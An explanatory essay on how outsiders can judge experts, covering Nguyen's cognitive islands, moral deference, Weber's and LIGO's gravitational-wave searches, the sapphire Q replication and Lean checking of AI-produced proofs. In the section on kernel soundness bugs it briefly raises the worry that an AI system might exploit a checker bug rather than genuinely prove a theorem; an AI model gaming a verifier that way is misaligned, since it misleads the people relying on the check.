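Track records only help if an outsider can recognise a success. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen starts from this limit and calls a domain *obvious* if it produces results that an average adult can judge. Axe throwing is one example, since an outsider can test a supposed expert by handing over an axe and pointing to a target. Few people can assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, which gives them some reason to trust the profession and its licences.

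In a *subtle* domain, outsiders can't tell good results from bad. One of Nguyen's examples is number theory, where an untrained reader can't distinguish a proof from gibberish. But a single field can contain both results that outsiders can check and results that they can't. Factoring is also part of number theory, and anyone who can multiply can check a factorisation.

Outsiders may still be able to judge a subtle field through its connections to other fields, using what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls *indirect calibration*. As Goldman describes it, Kitcher was writing about scientists who assess one another. A scientist first compares a colleague's opinions with their own and, if the colleague seems reliable, uses the colleague's opinions to assess a third person. Nguyen applies the idea to whole fields. People can see that nuclear reactors work, which is a reason to trust nuclear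 engineers. The engineers rely on particle physicists, so people have some reason to trust the physicists too.

A working technology is evidence only for the science used to design it. A nuclear reactor that works, for example, supports the physics its designers used, but they didn't need to know the lifespan of charmed particles.

A domain that is subtle and has no such connection is a *cognitive island*, where only an expert can identify another expert. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely islands but doesn't try to prove it. There are also near-islands, where outsiders could in principle test the experts but would find it very difficult. Elijah Millgram, another philosopher, gives the example of a university dean who has to judge a candidate's research. The dean relies on the department, which often just counts peer-reviewed publications and so leaves the judgement to specialists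 in a still narrower field.

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that people can never make use of moral experts, even if they exist, because recognising good moral advice takes the same knowledge that would make the advice unnecessary. Nguyen objects that this proves too much, since it would apply to every subject in which people need some expertise of their own to recognise experts. Trained musicians, for example, regularly ask one another for advice. Cholbi's argument works for a complete novice, but most people who want advice already know something about the subject, and even experts make mistakes.

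Nguyen gives several examples of how a partial expert can use a better one. Samantha takes moments to reach moral conclusions that take her friend a month, so the friend asks her what to do about a student's plagiarism when there is no time to think. Jed judges well on the moral questions his friend can assess, so the friend also trusts him on racial sensitivity, where the friend knows their own judgement is weak. Scott, an academic adviser, keeps producing arguments that his student comes to accept as better than the student's own. The last case matters most because it shows that people can recognise someone as better than themselves without simply favouring those who agree with them.

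All three choosers rely on their own judgement to pick the adviser. If that judgement is bad enough, the procedure makes it worse. Nguyen gives no figures, but a calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose people choose between two advisers by checking how often they agree with each one on yes-or-no questions. One adviser is right 90% of the time, the other is right 10% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent.

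| How often the chooser is right | Agreement with the good adviser | Agreement with the bad adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 26% |
| 30% | 34% | 66% |

The first chooser picks the good adviser and, by deferring, goes from being right 80% of the time to 90%. The second picks the bad adviser and drops from 30% to 10%. Both followed the same sensible-looking method, and neither can tell from the agreement rates whether they picked the good adviser. The method favors the better adviser only when the chooser's own judgment is right more than 50% of the time.

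Nguyen calls the second chooser's situation a *runaway echo chamber*. It can arise without laziness or dishonesty when people rely on experts to correct them, choose those experts by their own judgement, and have no independent check on that judgement. A manipulative broadcaster can also create an echo chamber about medicine or the climate, but outsiders have other ways to discover mistakes in those subjects. On an island, outsiders have no other way, so experts can refine a chooser's judgement but can't serve as a safety net.

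One drastic remedy would be to stop filtering and let everyone influence you. Nguyen reports computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this worked only if more confident people were also more often right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched. Nguyen concludes that runaway echo chambers are inevitable on islands. That seems too strong, because in the calculation they arise only if the chooser is wrong more often than right in every area. People whose judgement is good in some areas can use those areas to find help with the others, as Jed's friend did.

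### Is there an eye exam for morality?

Nguyen credits McGrath with the point that even if individuals can find good moral advisers, they may not be able to convince anyone else that they have. An optician can find out whose eyesight is poor without first settling what everyone is looking at, but there is no equivalent test of moral judgement. A libertarian and a progressive may agree on who counts as an economist and still disagree about which economists to trust. Nguyen thinks a similar dispute over moral experts has no solution as long as morality is an island, because each side would rely on its own disputed moral judgement to choose who should settle it.

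McGrath does not conclude that moral knowledge is impossible, or that deferring to others about morality is always wrong. People may improve their moral judgement by comparing their opinions with those of their community. She also thinks that observation can count for or against moral beliefs. Suppose a woman believes that her neighbour is a good person and that a certain practice is seriously wrong, and then learns that the neighbour does it. She may reasonably become less sure that it is wrong, though this evidence is only as good as her judgement of the neighbour. McGrath notes that the same reasoning misleads people in societies where decent people routinely do terrible things.

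A more promising test would be to track how life goes for people who take an adviser's advice. If their relationships repeatedly improved after they acted on it, and nothing else important had changed, that would be some evidence that the adviser knew something. Deciding what counts as an improvement takes moral judgement, but of a fairly elementary kind, and people who disagree about hard cases may agree on it. The test would be less useful for questions like whether to eat meat, where the advice may be right even if it doesn't benefit the person who takes it.

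McGrath's critics have focused on how people should regard those who disagree with them. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* attributes to her the view that, on controversial moral questions, people have no reason to think they are less likely to be wrong than their opponents. It replies that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reject this view on those two issues. Whether their advantage is an independent test depends on what it consists of. Opponents might concede that one side had better information or less to gain, but not that it had an advantage because it was right about marriage.

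Another puzzle is why moral deference seems so odd. In *Are there moral experts?*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath describes a man who thinks eating meat is fine but tells people that it is wrong because his wife told him so. It would not seem strange if he had turned left on her word because she had a better sense of direction. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that the man seems odd because he is deferring to an equal. Deferring to an equal can seem odd outside morality too, as in McGrath's example of two people at the same window, one of whom asks the other what the weather is like and simply takes their word for it. If this explanation is right, our discomfort with moral deference is not itself evidence that moral questions lack answers, or that nobody could test the experts.

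### When the verdict makes the answer correct

The experts discussed so far have been trying to find something out. But sometimes nobody can test a verdict because the verdict, or the reaction behind it, is what makes the answer correct. The two situations can look the same to an outsider, because in both a few people give verdicts, they may well agree, and nobody else has another way to find the answer.

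Suppose three sailors are the only survivors of a collision at sea. All three say that the captain changed course before the impact, and no log or recording is available. There may be nobody else to ask, but what the captain did doesn't depend on what they say. They could all be wrong, perhaps because they talked it over in the lifeboat and settled on one version. If divers later recover the ship's instruments, the data could show that the sailors were wrong.

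On one view, to be red just is to look red to people with normal sight in ordinary daylight. Mark Johnston introduced the term *response-dependent* for such properties in 1989. A colour-blind person can still be wrong about the colour of a car, and so can a whole crowd looking at it under a yellow street lamp. But if everyone with normal sight looks at the car carefully in daylight and it looks red to them all, then on this view no further fact could make them mistaken. Some philosophers instead identify colours with physical properties of surfaces, and would say that even these observers could be wrong.

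Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), explains the difference with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Do the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or are the acts pious because the gods love them? Wright similarly asks whether the opinions people form in the best conditions track the facts or determine them. He adds that someone who claims that opinion determines the facts has to specify the best conditions, such as "normal sight in daylight". If the best conditions were just "whatever it takes to be right", opinions formed in them would match the facts on any subject, including the sailors'.

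The distinction changes what a customer needs to trust. The sailors could all be wrong, and asking a fourth from the same lifeboat wouldn't help much. With colour, the responses of people with normal sight in daylight settle the answer, so asking more of these people is a good way to find it. The customer still has to trust that the judges are reporting honestly, that the light is good, and that these are the right people to ask, since a paint company that wants to please its buyers won't learn much from a panel of its own chemists.

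McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that she started by assuming that moral questions have objectively correct answers. If morality were a matter of taste, deferring to others on moral questions would make no more sense than coming to like a food one dislikes because someone else said it was good. The fear that an entire body of moral experts has gone wrong likewise makes sense only if there is something for them to get wrong.

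Klem's impatient batter could have objected by asking Wright's question, whether an umpire calls a strike because the pitch was in the zone or the pitch is a strike only because the umpire says so. People who want to escape correction have an incentive to blur this distinction.

### From "no independent test" to "only trust"

When an outsider can't test a verdict directly, it is tempting to conclude that they can only trust the judge. For a question that has an answer apart from the judge's say-so, this follows only if several other things are also true:

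- the verdict will have no consequences that the outsider can recognise, even later;
- no field that the outsider can test depends on it;
- the outsider has no competence of their own, on this question or a related one, with which to assess the judge;
- any agreement between judges would be just as likely if they were wrong.

These conditions rarely hold completely. For example, a publisher who reads no Korean might be deciding whether to buy the rights to a Korean novel. A reader who knows the language reports that the heroine's sister drowns in chapter nine and that the prose is beautiful. The publisher can send the book to a second reader who has never spoken to the first. If the second reader also reports that the sister drowns in chapter nine, they are very unlikely to have both guessed it, because so many other things could happen in a chapter. The publisher can conclude that both readers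 probably read the book.

Agreement about the prose is much weaker evidence. The two readers could agree by chance, since there are only a few possible verdicts, or because they learned the same tastes from the same teachers. The publisher has read plenty of novels in English and could pay for a sample translation and judge that, but it may read better or worse than the original, depending on the translator. Sales of the first reader's earlier recommendations would help if the publisher mainly wants to know what will sell, but they are a less direct guide to what is well written.

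The publisher might also reason that someone so careful about the plot is probably careful about the prose. Jed's friend made the same inference, which is only as strong as the connection between the two skills. Someone can summarise a plot very well and still be a poor judge of prose. The publisher therefore doesn't have to take the whole report on trust, but still has to trust mainly the reader's judgment of Korean prose and that "beautiful" means the same thing to the reader as to the people who will buy the book.

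## Two laboratory measurements that outsiders could not check

Physicists who doubt a colleague's measurement can repeat it themselves, which the publisher can't do. But repeating it only works as a check if they do it properly, and sometimes nobody can tell whether they did.

### Weber's aluminium bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that violent events, such as the merger of two black holes, send out faint ripples in space and time called gravitational waves. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with large aluminium bars. He hung each bar in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. A passing wave should make a bar vibrate, but ordinary noise does too. Weber therefore ran two bars far apart and counted how often both signals jumped at the same moment. He then shifted one record in time and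 counted again, to see how many matches chance alone would produce. Any extra matches in the unshifted records might be gravitational waves. In 1969 he claimed about seven events a day.

That was about a thousand times more than physicists expected from relativity, as Franklin (2010) recounts in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. Other groups still found the claim credible enough to build detectors, and six of them reported finding nothing.

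In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that these failures did not settle the matter on their own. A good detector is one that gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and finding that out takes a good detector. This circle, which Collins called the *experimenter's regress*, is a laboratory version of the problem of the criterion.

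Physicists can usually avoid this problem because they agree on what counts as success. For example, they can tell that a high-powered laser works if it vaporises concrete. They had no such agreed test for gravitational waves. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's set of slides on the book, lists what scientists told Collins they relied on instead, including an experimenter's honesty, the prestige of the university and even nationality. Feiten objects that people may use such criteria even when scientific ones are available.

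### Did calibration settle it?

Allan Franklin, a physicist who also writes on the history and philosophy of science, argued in 1994 that the critics had good, ordinary reasons to reject Weber's claim. They had calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy, which the detectors picked up. Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses, whether he or his critics used it. The critics had also exchanged data and programs, and Franklin adds that they found no waves when they applied Weber's preferred method to their own data.

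Weber admitted that the critics' method was better at finding short pulses. But his own method found more events in his data, so he concluded that real gravitational waves must come in longer pulses. This is an example of the regress, because he used the disputed result to decide which calibration mattered. Another physicist, Ronald Drever, had looked for longer pulses and found none.

Some of the other evidence could be judged without knowing what gravitational waves are like. In December 1974 the IBM physicist Richard Garwin described several problems in a letter, which appears with Weber's reply in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. A programming error had created nearly all the matches on one four-day tape. Weber had also reported an excess of matches between his detector and one in Rochester, without realising that one clock was on Eastern Daylight Time and the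 other on Greenwich Mean Time, so the signals he matched had been recorded four hours apart.

Garwin's colleague James Levine then produced an apparent signal from random numbers. He split two streams of random numbers into 40 segments and tried three thresholds on each stream, which gave nine combinations per segment. He kept only the best combination for each segment and got 258 more matches than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess about six times the usual random variation. This showed that selection could create a convincing signal, but not that Weber had selected his data this way. Weber replied that the corrected tape still showed eight events a day, that he had never published the Rochester result as a detection, and that Garwin's detector was among the least sensitive in operation.

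The clock mistake is a problem for Weber even if one accepts the regress, because it shows that his procedure could find an apparent signal where there was none. A wave moving at the speed of light doesn't take four hours to reach Rochester, and one can know that without a working detector. The mistake doesn't show that all his results were spurious, and an excess as small as the one he reported sometimes occurs by chance.

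Collins answers Franklin that a calibration pulse is a substitute for a gravitational wave, and somebody has to assume that it affects the bar in the same way. The critics' electrostatic pulse pushed on one end of the bar, whereas a wave would act on all of it. One researcher was worried enough about this to try calibrating a detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his case for longer by rejecting electrostatic calibration. He denies ever claiming that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He thinks the results were ambiguous, since a physicist who found nothing might have lacked skill. In *Son of Seven Sexes*, Collins (1981) credits Garwin with the first unambiguous published rejection, which seemed to prompt others to follow.

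Collins is right that Weber always had another reply, but each one required gravitational waves to have some new property, and Weber never explained why critics who used his own method found nothing. A claim that can be defended only by adding assumptions is less likely to be true, even if nobody can refute it. By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim, though he defended it until he died in 2000.

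In *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), Franklin and Collins write that they no longer disagree over deep principles of knowledge. They agree that the acceptance of scientific results is partly social, but still differ over historical method and what particular scientists were trying to do.

### Fake signals in a sealed envelope

Physicists faced a more demanding test with later detectors. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) uses lasers to measure tiny movements of mirrors at two sites, in Washington State and Louisiana. Its staff can move the mirrors to imitate a passing gravitational wave. In a *blind injection*, a few team members do this secretly, and the analysts have to decide whether any signal they find is real.

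The team made two such injections during the observing run of 2005–07. In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins (2011) describes how physicists argued for 18 months over one, the "Equinox Event", knowing that it might be fake. The other imitated two dense stars spiralling together. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), a routine quality check had excluded that stretch of data because of ground vibrations in Louisiana. When the analysts looked more closely, they found that the signal did not resemble the false alarms that such vibrations cause. The exercise showed that a check meant to remove noise could also remove a good signal.

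The most famous injection, on September 16, 2010, seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists nicknamed it the Big Dog. By LIGO's account, they estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence only once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee reviewed it, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On March 14, 2011, with 300 people in the room, somebody opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

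The analysts had found the signal, but they thought it came from two black holes, when the team had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. The mismatch came from the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had the wrong sign at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the intended details.

In a blind injection, unlike the ordinary calibration available to Weber's critics, the analysts can't keep adjusting their methods to recover a known signal, because they don't know when a signal was injected or whether one was. The envelope records whether there was an injection, so the right answer doesn't depend on the analysts' agreement, or even on whether gravitational waves exist. As Collins (2018) argues in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, the analysts still had to agree on assumptions that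 no calculation could prove, but opening the envelope tested the conclusion they had reached with those assumptions.

Because the injected signal is fake, the test can't show that real waves have the expected form. A few injections also give only a rough idea of how often the analysts would miss a signal, and little idea of how often they would announce one that wasn't there.

It also depends on good records. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, re-examined old LIGO data with modern software and found what looked like the merger of two neutron stars on June 5, 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong signal less than once in a billion years. But the estimate covered only noise, and the signal was another injection, a test missing from the public list. They discovered this only when they found its trace in the channel used to move one of the mirrors.

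On September 14, 2015, LIGO detected a real signal from two merging black holes. According to slides by LIGO (2017), the scientists remembered the Big Dog and were told that nobody had convened an injection team this time. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) reports that they then injected imitations of the new signal to confirm that their search could recover them. Collins, who had followed the field since 1972, decided within days that it was "the real thing". He expects that physicists will be able to judge later experiments by their results, now that they agree on what a successful detection looks like.

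### The sapphire that rang for too long

The second dispute began with a search for better mirrors for these detectors. Engineers wanted a material with a high *quality factor*, or Q, which measures how slowly a vibrating object stops ringing. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the strength of its vibration halves in about 0.22 × Q/f seconds. These crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve with a Q of 4 × 10⁸, but less than five minutes with a Q of 5 × 10⁷.

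For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Q values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them. Before the summer of 1999, none had got above about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

There were reasons to take the claim seriously. It broke no known law, and most mistakes in such an experiment make the crystal lose energy to its supports, which shortens the ringing and lowers the reading. But a dishonest experimenter could easily have faked the time scale. The Russians might also have had special crystals developed for the military, in which case Western groups would have failed to reproduce the result however well they worked.

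In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Russian physicist, whom Collins calls "Checkhov", then spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody obtained a high value on either visit, but the Glasgow group came away convinced that the Russian results were right.

Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, tried 20 ways of suspending it and got no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he replied that he had checked the Moscow notebooks and this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in paranormal research, people would take such an exchange almost as disproof. He asked the group's leader, "Donald", why he still believed Checkhov. Donald said that the changes Checkhov suggested to the apparatus improved the readings, and the changes he warned against made them worse.

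Besides having a good impression of Checkhov, Donald had seen him make predictions about the apparatus that came true, which is a short track record of the kind Goldman recommends. This was good evidence that Checkhov knew how to do the experiment, but weaker evidence for the particular numbers from Moscow.

Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. In mid-June, after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, the group measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such value in the West. They got a similar result with an American-grown crystal, so the Russians' crystals were not the explanation. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on an American-grown sample and with no Russian present. An Australian group also briefly reported an independent replication that July.

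The Stanford measurement vindicated Glasgow's trust, since Checkhov was not there to influence the reading. But the person who made it had learned by watching him, so it was less independent than one by a group that had never met the Russians. A value above 10⁸ confirms that sapphire can ring far longer than Western groups had thought, but not that it reaches 4 × 10⁸.

### What Glasgow had to learn in person

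The Glasgow group had lacked what the chemist Michael Polanyi called *tacit knowledge*. Collins defines it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but can't, or don't, set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. He divides it into five kinds:

| Kind | Example | Can someone write it down later? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | Using a weaker vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time | Yes, given willingness and space |
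| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't think to mention it and the learner doesn't know to ask | Hanging the crystal from a very short thread | Yes, once they see that it matters |
| Ostensive: a person has to see or feel it | How much grease to put on the thread | Not adequately, though equipment may later replace the skill |
| Unrecognised: neither person knows that it matters | A habit of preparing the thread that affects the result | Yes, if researchers discover its importance |
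| Uncognised or uncognisable: people do it without knowing how | Forming grammatical sentences in one's own language | Philosophers disagree |

Written instructions were not enough to teach someone how to grease the thread. The Moscow group had published a book that mentioned pork fat, but nobody could describe the right amount. Too little made the thread stick and slip, and too much made the crystal wobble. Checkhov sometimes greased a fine silk thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and found that only some people had suitable skin, so their notebooks recorded whose grease they had used.

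Donald said that above all they learned patience. They used to accept a reading if several runs in one morning agreed, whereas Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one. Their earlier readings had agreed because each run lost energy in the same way.

### How long should a checker keep trying?

A failed replication may mean that the original claim is false or that the people checking it lack the skill. How much weight it deserves depends on how hard the experiment is. Suppose a group starts at even odds on a claim and fails 20 times in a row. If a newcomer would succeed in 30% of attempts were the claim true, the group should now think it almost certainly false. If a newcomer would succeed in only 5%, there is still about a 26% chance that it is true. (This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a false claim never produces a success.)

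The people who best know how hard a measurement is are often the ones who claim to have made it. This is awkward for the checker, because an honest expert and a mistaken one would both say "you need more practice." The Glasgow group kept going because they trusted Checkhov, and might otherwise have stopped before they succeeded. Collins therefore suggests that papers report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it takes now. These figures would still come from the claimant, but they would help other laboratories judge when to give up.

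Trust could just as easily have kept a group working for years on a false result. Sapphire was a favourable case because a long ring is hard to produce by accident, much harder than Weber's apparent signals, and one good measurement could largely settle the question.

These two histories can't show how often replication depends on trust, or how often that trust is justified. Both come from the same small field, and Collins studied them because they were difficult. Historians can also disagree about a single episode, as Collins and Franklin did over Weber. Kinzel discusses such disagreements in *Pluralism in Historiography*. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need to choose a large set of claims before knowing which were true, and record how many laboratories tried to repeat each one, how long they persisted and what they found.

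## Proofs checked by computers and proofs checked by referees

Checking a mathematical proof requires no special equipment, so anyone with enough training can in principle do it, but some proofs are too long for this to be practical. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on the proof for four years and then said they were "99%" sure.

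Hales decided that only a computer could end the argument. In 2003 he announced a project to write the whole proof in a form that a program could check, and he finished it in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 person-years and produced about 500,000 lines. He calls the result a *formal proof*, meaning one that a program has checked down to the basic rules of logic.

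AI systems have since made formal proofs much quicker to write. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had produced in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, too long for any panel of referees to read, so confidence in it depends heavily on the program that checks it.

### How Lean checks a proof

The most popular such program among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. In programming, every piece of data has a *type*, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and the computer can reject a list of names where a number belongs. Lean applies this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a piece of data of that type, called a *proof term*.

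Take the theorem "if A and B are true, then B and A are true". A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A first and a proof of B second. A proof term for the theorem is therefore a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. In Lean it looks like this:

`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

A small part of Lean called the *kernel* works out what this function proves. The input h is a proof of "A and B", so h.2 proves B, h.1 proves A, and the output proves "B and A". That matches the stated theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had forgotten to swap h.1 and h.2, the function would prove only that "A and B" implies "A and B", so the kernel would reject it.

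People seldom write long proof terms by hand. They give Lean higher-level commands that build the term, or they have an AI system do it. The finished term is in effect a certificate. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that only the kernel needs to be trustworthy, because it checks the term wherever it came from.

A proof can also use anything in Mathlib, a shared library that Hales says contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

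### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, the function's value is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing.

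According to Mint (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI model Claude late on November 15, 2026. On November 20 he released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, so nobody could rely on his understanding of it either.

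The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. It applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The tests are whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a fault in Lean.

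Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks. By the evening of November 20, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had recorded these results:

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken or missing code | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the theorem | A hidden assumption | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
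| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | An altered definition | Identical, byte for byte |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | A step that bypassed the kernel | All accepted |
| Run other kernels | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Three accepted |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A proof of something else | Match |

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The second check matters because anyone can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by adding it as an axiom, and Lean would compile the file without an error. The three standard axioms are general principles that most of Mathlib uses. One of them allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

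For the last check, volunteers made a separate file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. A project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), not Alpöge, had put that statement into Mathlib well before there was a proof to check. Weber's critics had no fixed statement to check his claims against, since he could always revise his account of what a gravitational wave looked like.

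Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so a malicious author could in theory tamper with the check. Exporting the proof to a file that can't run anything avoids this problem, and Sutherland ran two other kernels on the 62-gigabyte export. One, nanoda, is written in a different programming language from Lean's own and checked the export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. The other, con-leche, took three and a quarter minutes on 64 threads. A third kernel, lean4lean, checked the compiled files one by one instead. It stopped on five files because they exceeded its step limit, and accepted them once he raised the limit.

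A few of the slower runs were unfinished when the communities made their announcement, and some were still in progress in Sutherland's log on November 22, according to menow.fr. By then Lean's kernel had accepted every file individually. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels in his test accepted it the next day.

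Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. That would be a serious weakness if the results depended on trusting Claude. But ordinary programs produced the verdicts, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file, and Sutherland posted the files and the commands. Anyone with Lean and about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main check and, unlike the Glasgow physicists, doesn't need a visit from the person who did it first.

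### A proof about the checker

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. The worst kind, a *soundness bug*, lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people found very few of these for years, then many in 2026, once AI models had become good at looking for them. Some people worried that an AI system might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

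One protection is to use several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is Goldman's point about a second expert, whose agreement is worth more when the two wouldn't make the same mistake. But the kernels all implement Lean's rules of logic. If those rules allowed a contradiction, every kernel could follow them correctly and still accept a false theorem.

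Breitner wanted a checker that would rule this out. His con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false theorem. The guarantee holds if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradiction, which few mathematicians doubt. The proofs don't cover a faulty memory chip, which is one reason to run the check on more than one machine.

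Breitner proved that con-leche never accepts a false theorem, but this doesn't guarantee that it will accept a correct proof. A program that rejected everything would also never accept a false theorem. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean gave no verdict on Alpöge's proof, because it used a construction they didn't support. This was inconvenient but consistent with what Breitner had proved. Sutherland got his verdict from a newer version.

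More ordinary programs need the same care. Suppose a company buys a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this, so the company must also specify that the output contain exactly the names it put in. If the proof covers lists of up to a thousand names, the company still doesn't know whether the program sorts longer ones correctly. If the proof assumes that only one person uses the program at a time, it doesn't apply when several people do. A customer can get the wrong program even with a flawless proof, just as the twenty successful rounds confirmed AB for someone who needed BA.

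### Proving the statement one meant

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That is right about the proof, but people still have to read the formal statement to determine whether it is the Riemann hypothesis.

In this case there is little to read. In words, Mathlib's definition is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader needs to know that natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(n + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the definition excludes that point.

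The reader must also trust that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it. There is also indirect evidence, because the project that produced the definition used the same body of theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a famous result about primes. A serious mistake in the theory would probably have hindered that proof.

A small slip in writing a theorem formally can change its meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. On Xena, Buzzard gives a plausible formal version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes this version false.

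This sort of slip is fairly safe, because nobody will be able to prove the false statement. A slip that makes the problem easier is worse, because someone may prove the easier version and appear to have solved the original.

Something like this happened in November 2025 with problem 124 on a website that collects questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean that this is possible for every set of bases that meets a certain condition. But the formal version counted 1 as a power of each base, since any number to the power 0 is 1.

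With the ones included, the available numbers, in order, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Each is at most one more than the sum of all those before it. For example, the first five can make every total up to 10, so adding the next number, 7, extends this to every total up to 17. Continuing this way reaches every whole number.

The argument fails at its first step without the ones. Erdős and three colleagues had asked the harder question in a 1996 paper, where 1 is excluded and any number of other small powers may be excluded too. Aristotle's proof didn't settle that question. Erdős had also stated the problem more loosely elsewhere, so the formal version was a fair reading of some of his statements. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but it took mathematicians who knew the 1996 paper to notice that the proof answered an easier question.

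Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't cover its main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

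Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of algebraic objects. Its definitions depend on around 5,600 lines of code. When Buzzard wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

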